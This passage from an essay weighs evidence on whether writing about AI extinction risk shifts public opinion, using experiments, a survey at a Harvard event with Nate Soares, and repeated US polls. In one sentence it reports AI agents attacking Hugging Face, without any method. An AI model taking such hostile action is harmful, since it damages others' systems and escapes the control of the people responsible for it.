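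In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's average rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to just over one person in four moving up a point. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential disaster.

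One result from the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would be expected to pass the usual significance test by luck. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly failed the test. It also didn't recur in the third and largest experiment, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points.

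So the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public has little support, at least for headlines and for effects within a few minutes. These experiments can't settle whether it distracts institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it does, by diverting funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Concern may not lead to action, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced a lasting mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. The "Freeze AI" walkouts, where protesters hardly mentioned extinction to reporters, fit this view fairly well.

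### An evening with one of the authors

The closest thing to a test of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, one of the book's authors, gave a 13-minute talk based on it, discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised objections, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Soares therefore helped measure the persuasiveness of his own book, though the paper states its limits openly.

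Survey respondents estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

| How much people said they already knew | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
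| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense because newcomers had the most to learn. It is encouraging for people who write introductions, especially since the newcomers raised their estimates despite hearing objections. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

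The audience had also chosen to come. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was 93% before Soares spoke and 96% afterwards, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. If Kestin and Soares had surveyed people only at the end, the talk might have seemed responsible for the whole 26-point difference from the national figure, although at least 23 of those points were there before it began.

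### Why a book might work differently

A book could change readers' minds more than any of these short texts. It has room to answer objections, and a reader who spends eight hours with an argument may remember it longer than someone who spends two minutes on it in a paid survey. Readers also discuss books with friends or in groups, which might strengthen the effect, as the events at Pennsylvania may have done.

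A book could change fewer minds than the short texts used in experiments. Survey participants read what they are given because they are paid to, but someone who dislikes a book's first chapter can stop. People who buy a book with "Everyone Dies" on the cover may already agree with it, and those it might persuade may never open it. A book's total effect depends on how many people read it, how many of them disagreed beforehand and how many of those it persuades. Experiments with short texts give some information about only the last of these.

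### Polls before and after the book

Opinion polls include people who never read the book. For that reason they can show how much the public changed, but not why.

Four organisations have asked the same questions more than once in the relevant period. The Existential Risk Observatory repeats its question about the three most likely causes of extinction, and gives the results in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Pew Research Center asks every year whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, and reports the answers in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked twice in 2026 how AI will affect the country, surveying mostly the same people both times.

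| Answer | Before the book | After it, up to mid-July 2026 | After the summer's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names AI among three likely causes of extinction | 15% (April 2024) | 24% (December 2025) | 34% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | – |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | – |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | – | 42% (February–March 2026), then 39% (June–July 2026) | – |

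More Americans now connect AI with extinction, according to surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory. The last rise was from 24% to 34%, but each survey polled only about 300 people, through a website that pays participants, so the true rise could plausibly be anything from 3 to 17 points. The Observatory considers the upward trend real but warns that the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself.

General concern about AI hardly changed over the year in which the book came out. The big increase in concern measured by Pew came much earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The small fall measured by Annenberg between spring and summer is well within the margin of error, although opposition to local data centres among the same public rose from 49% to 61%.

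Other polls from September 2026 are harder to use because earlier results for the same questions aren't available. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In 2025, 43% told YouGov (2025) that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but the two questions differ, so the gap between the figures is not a reliable measure of how opinion changed.

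People who are alarmed also don't necessarily support the remedy Yudkowsky and Soares propose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but very few want to stop it completely. They would rather slow it down, and most think the country must develop it faster than China. But the Existential Risk Observatory says people who are aware of the risk often support a government-imposed pause. The wording of the question probably explains some of the difference.

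### Why a rise can't be credited to a book

A book can easily get too much credit for a change in public opinion. In 2023, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race, according to YouGov. By December 2024 this had fallen to 36%, as MarketingProfs reports. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out that September, but if it had come out in April, its supporters could have credited it with the six-point rise.

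The number of people who read the book also limits how much it can have changed opinion directly. The United States has about 260 million adults, so a 10-point rise means about 26 million people. If the book had sold 200,000 copies there, three people had read each copy, and all of them had changed their minds, that would be 600,000 people, or less than a quarter of a percentage point.

The book could still have influenced people who never read it, through interviews, reviews and politicians such as Sherman. But those people had other reasons to worry at the same time. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic employee resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) lists other recent events, including fights over data centres across the country and Dario Amodei's warning of an "unusually painful" disruption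 to jobs. Films and open letters about AI also competed with the book for attention. The Existential Risk Observatory would presumably be glad to credit campaigners, but its author suggests faster AI progress and the summer's incidents as the causes of concern.

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 14 points in 11 months. Jobs aren't the subject of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so something was making Americans more pessimistic about AI in general. Politics seems to matter too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. It would be odd for this book to persuade only liberals, since it carries praise from retired generals and national security officials.

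To isolate the book's effect, researchers would need to compare people who heard the same news but were chosen at random to get the book or not. The experiment with free copies would allow this comparison.

### What readers report

Some people say a book changed their mind. One Goodreads reviewer finished McKee's *Uncontrollable* more open to the argument, and some students credit Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into AI safety. But even a thoughtful reader may not move in the direction the writer wants. *Uncontrollable* led Peter McCluskey to lower his estimate of the chance of extinction.

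Readers' reports that a book changed their minds are probably sincere, but they don't show how often this happens. Readers who finish a book unmoved, or give up partway through, seldom write about it, and those who do rarely write to the author. A hundred career changes would be an extraordinary result for a book with 10,000 readers but a modest one for a book with a million.

People can also be wrong about what changed their minds. Someone already moving towards a career in AI safety is more likely than most people to pick up a book about it, and may later remember the book as the reason for their choice. Sherman could also be mistaken for someone the book persuaded, though his warnings began 20 years before it.

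Surveys of average opinion may miss the readers who matter most to advocates. Orpheus thought about four people accounted for most of the value of his meetings in Washington. If a book doesn't change 9,990 readers but leads ten others to do important research or draft a law, a survey would find no effect. To count those ten, someone would have to ask people who enter the field what they would have done without the book, and they may not know.
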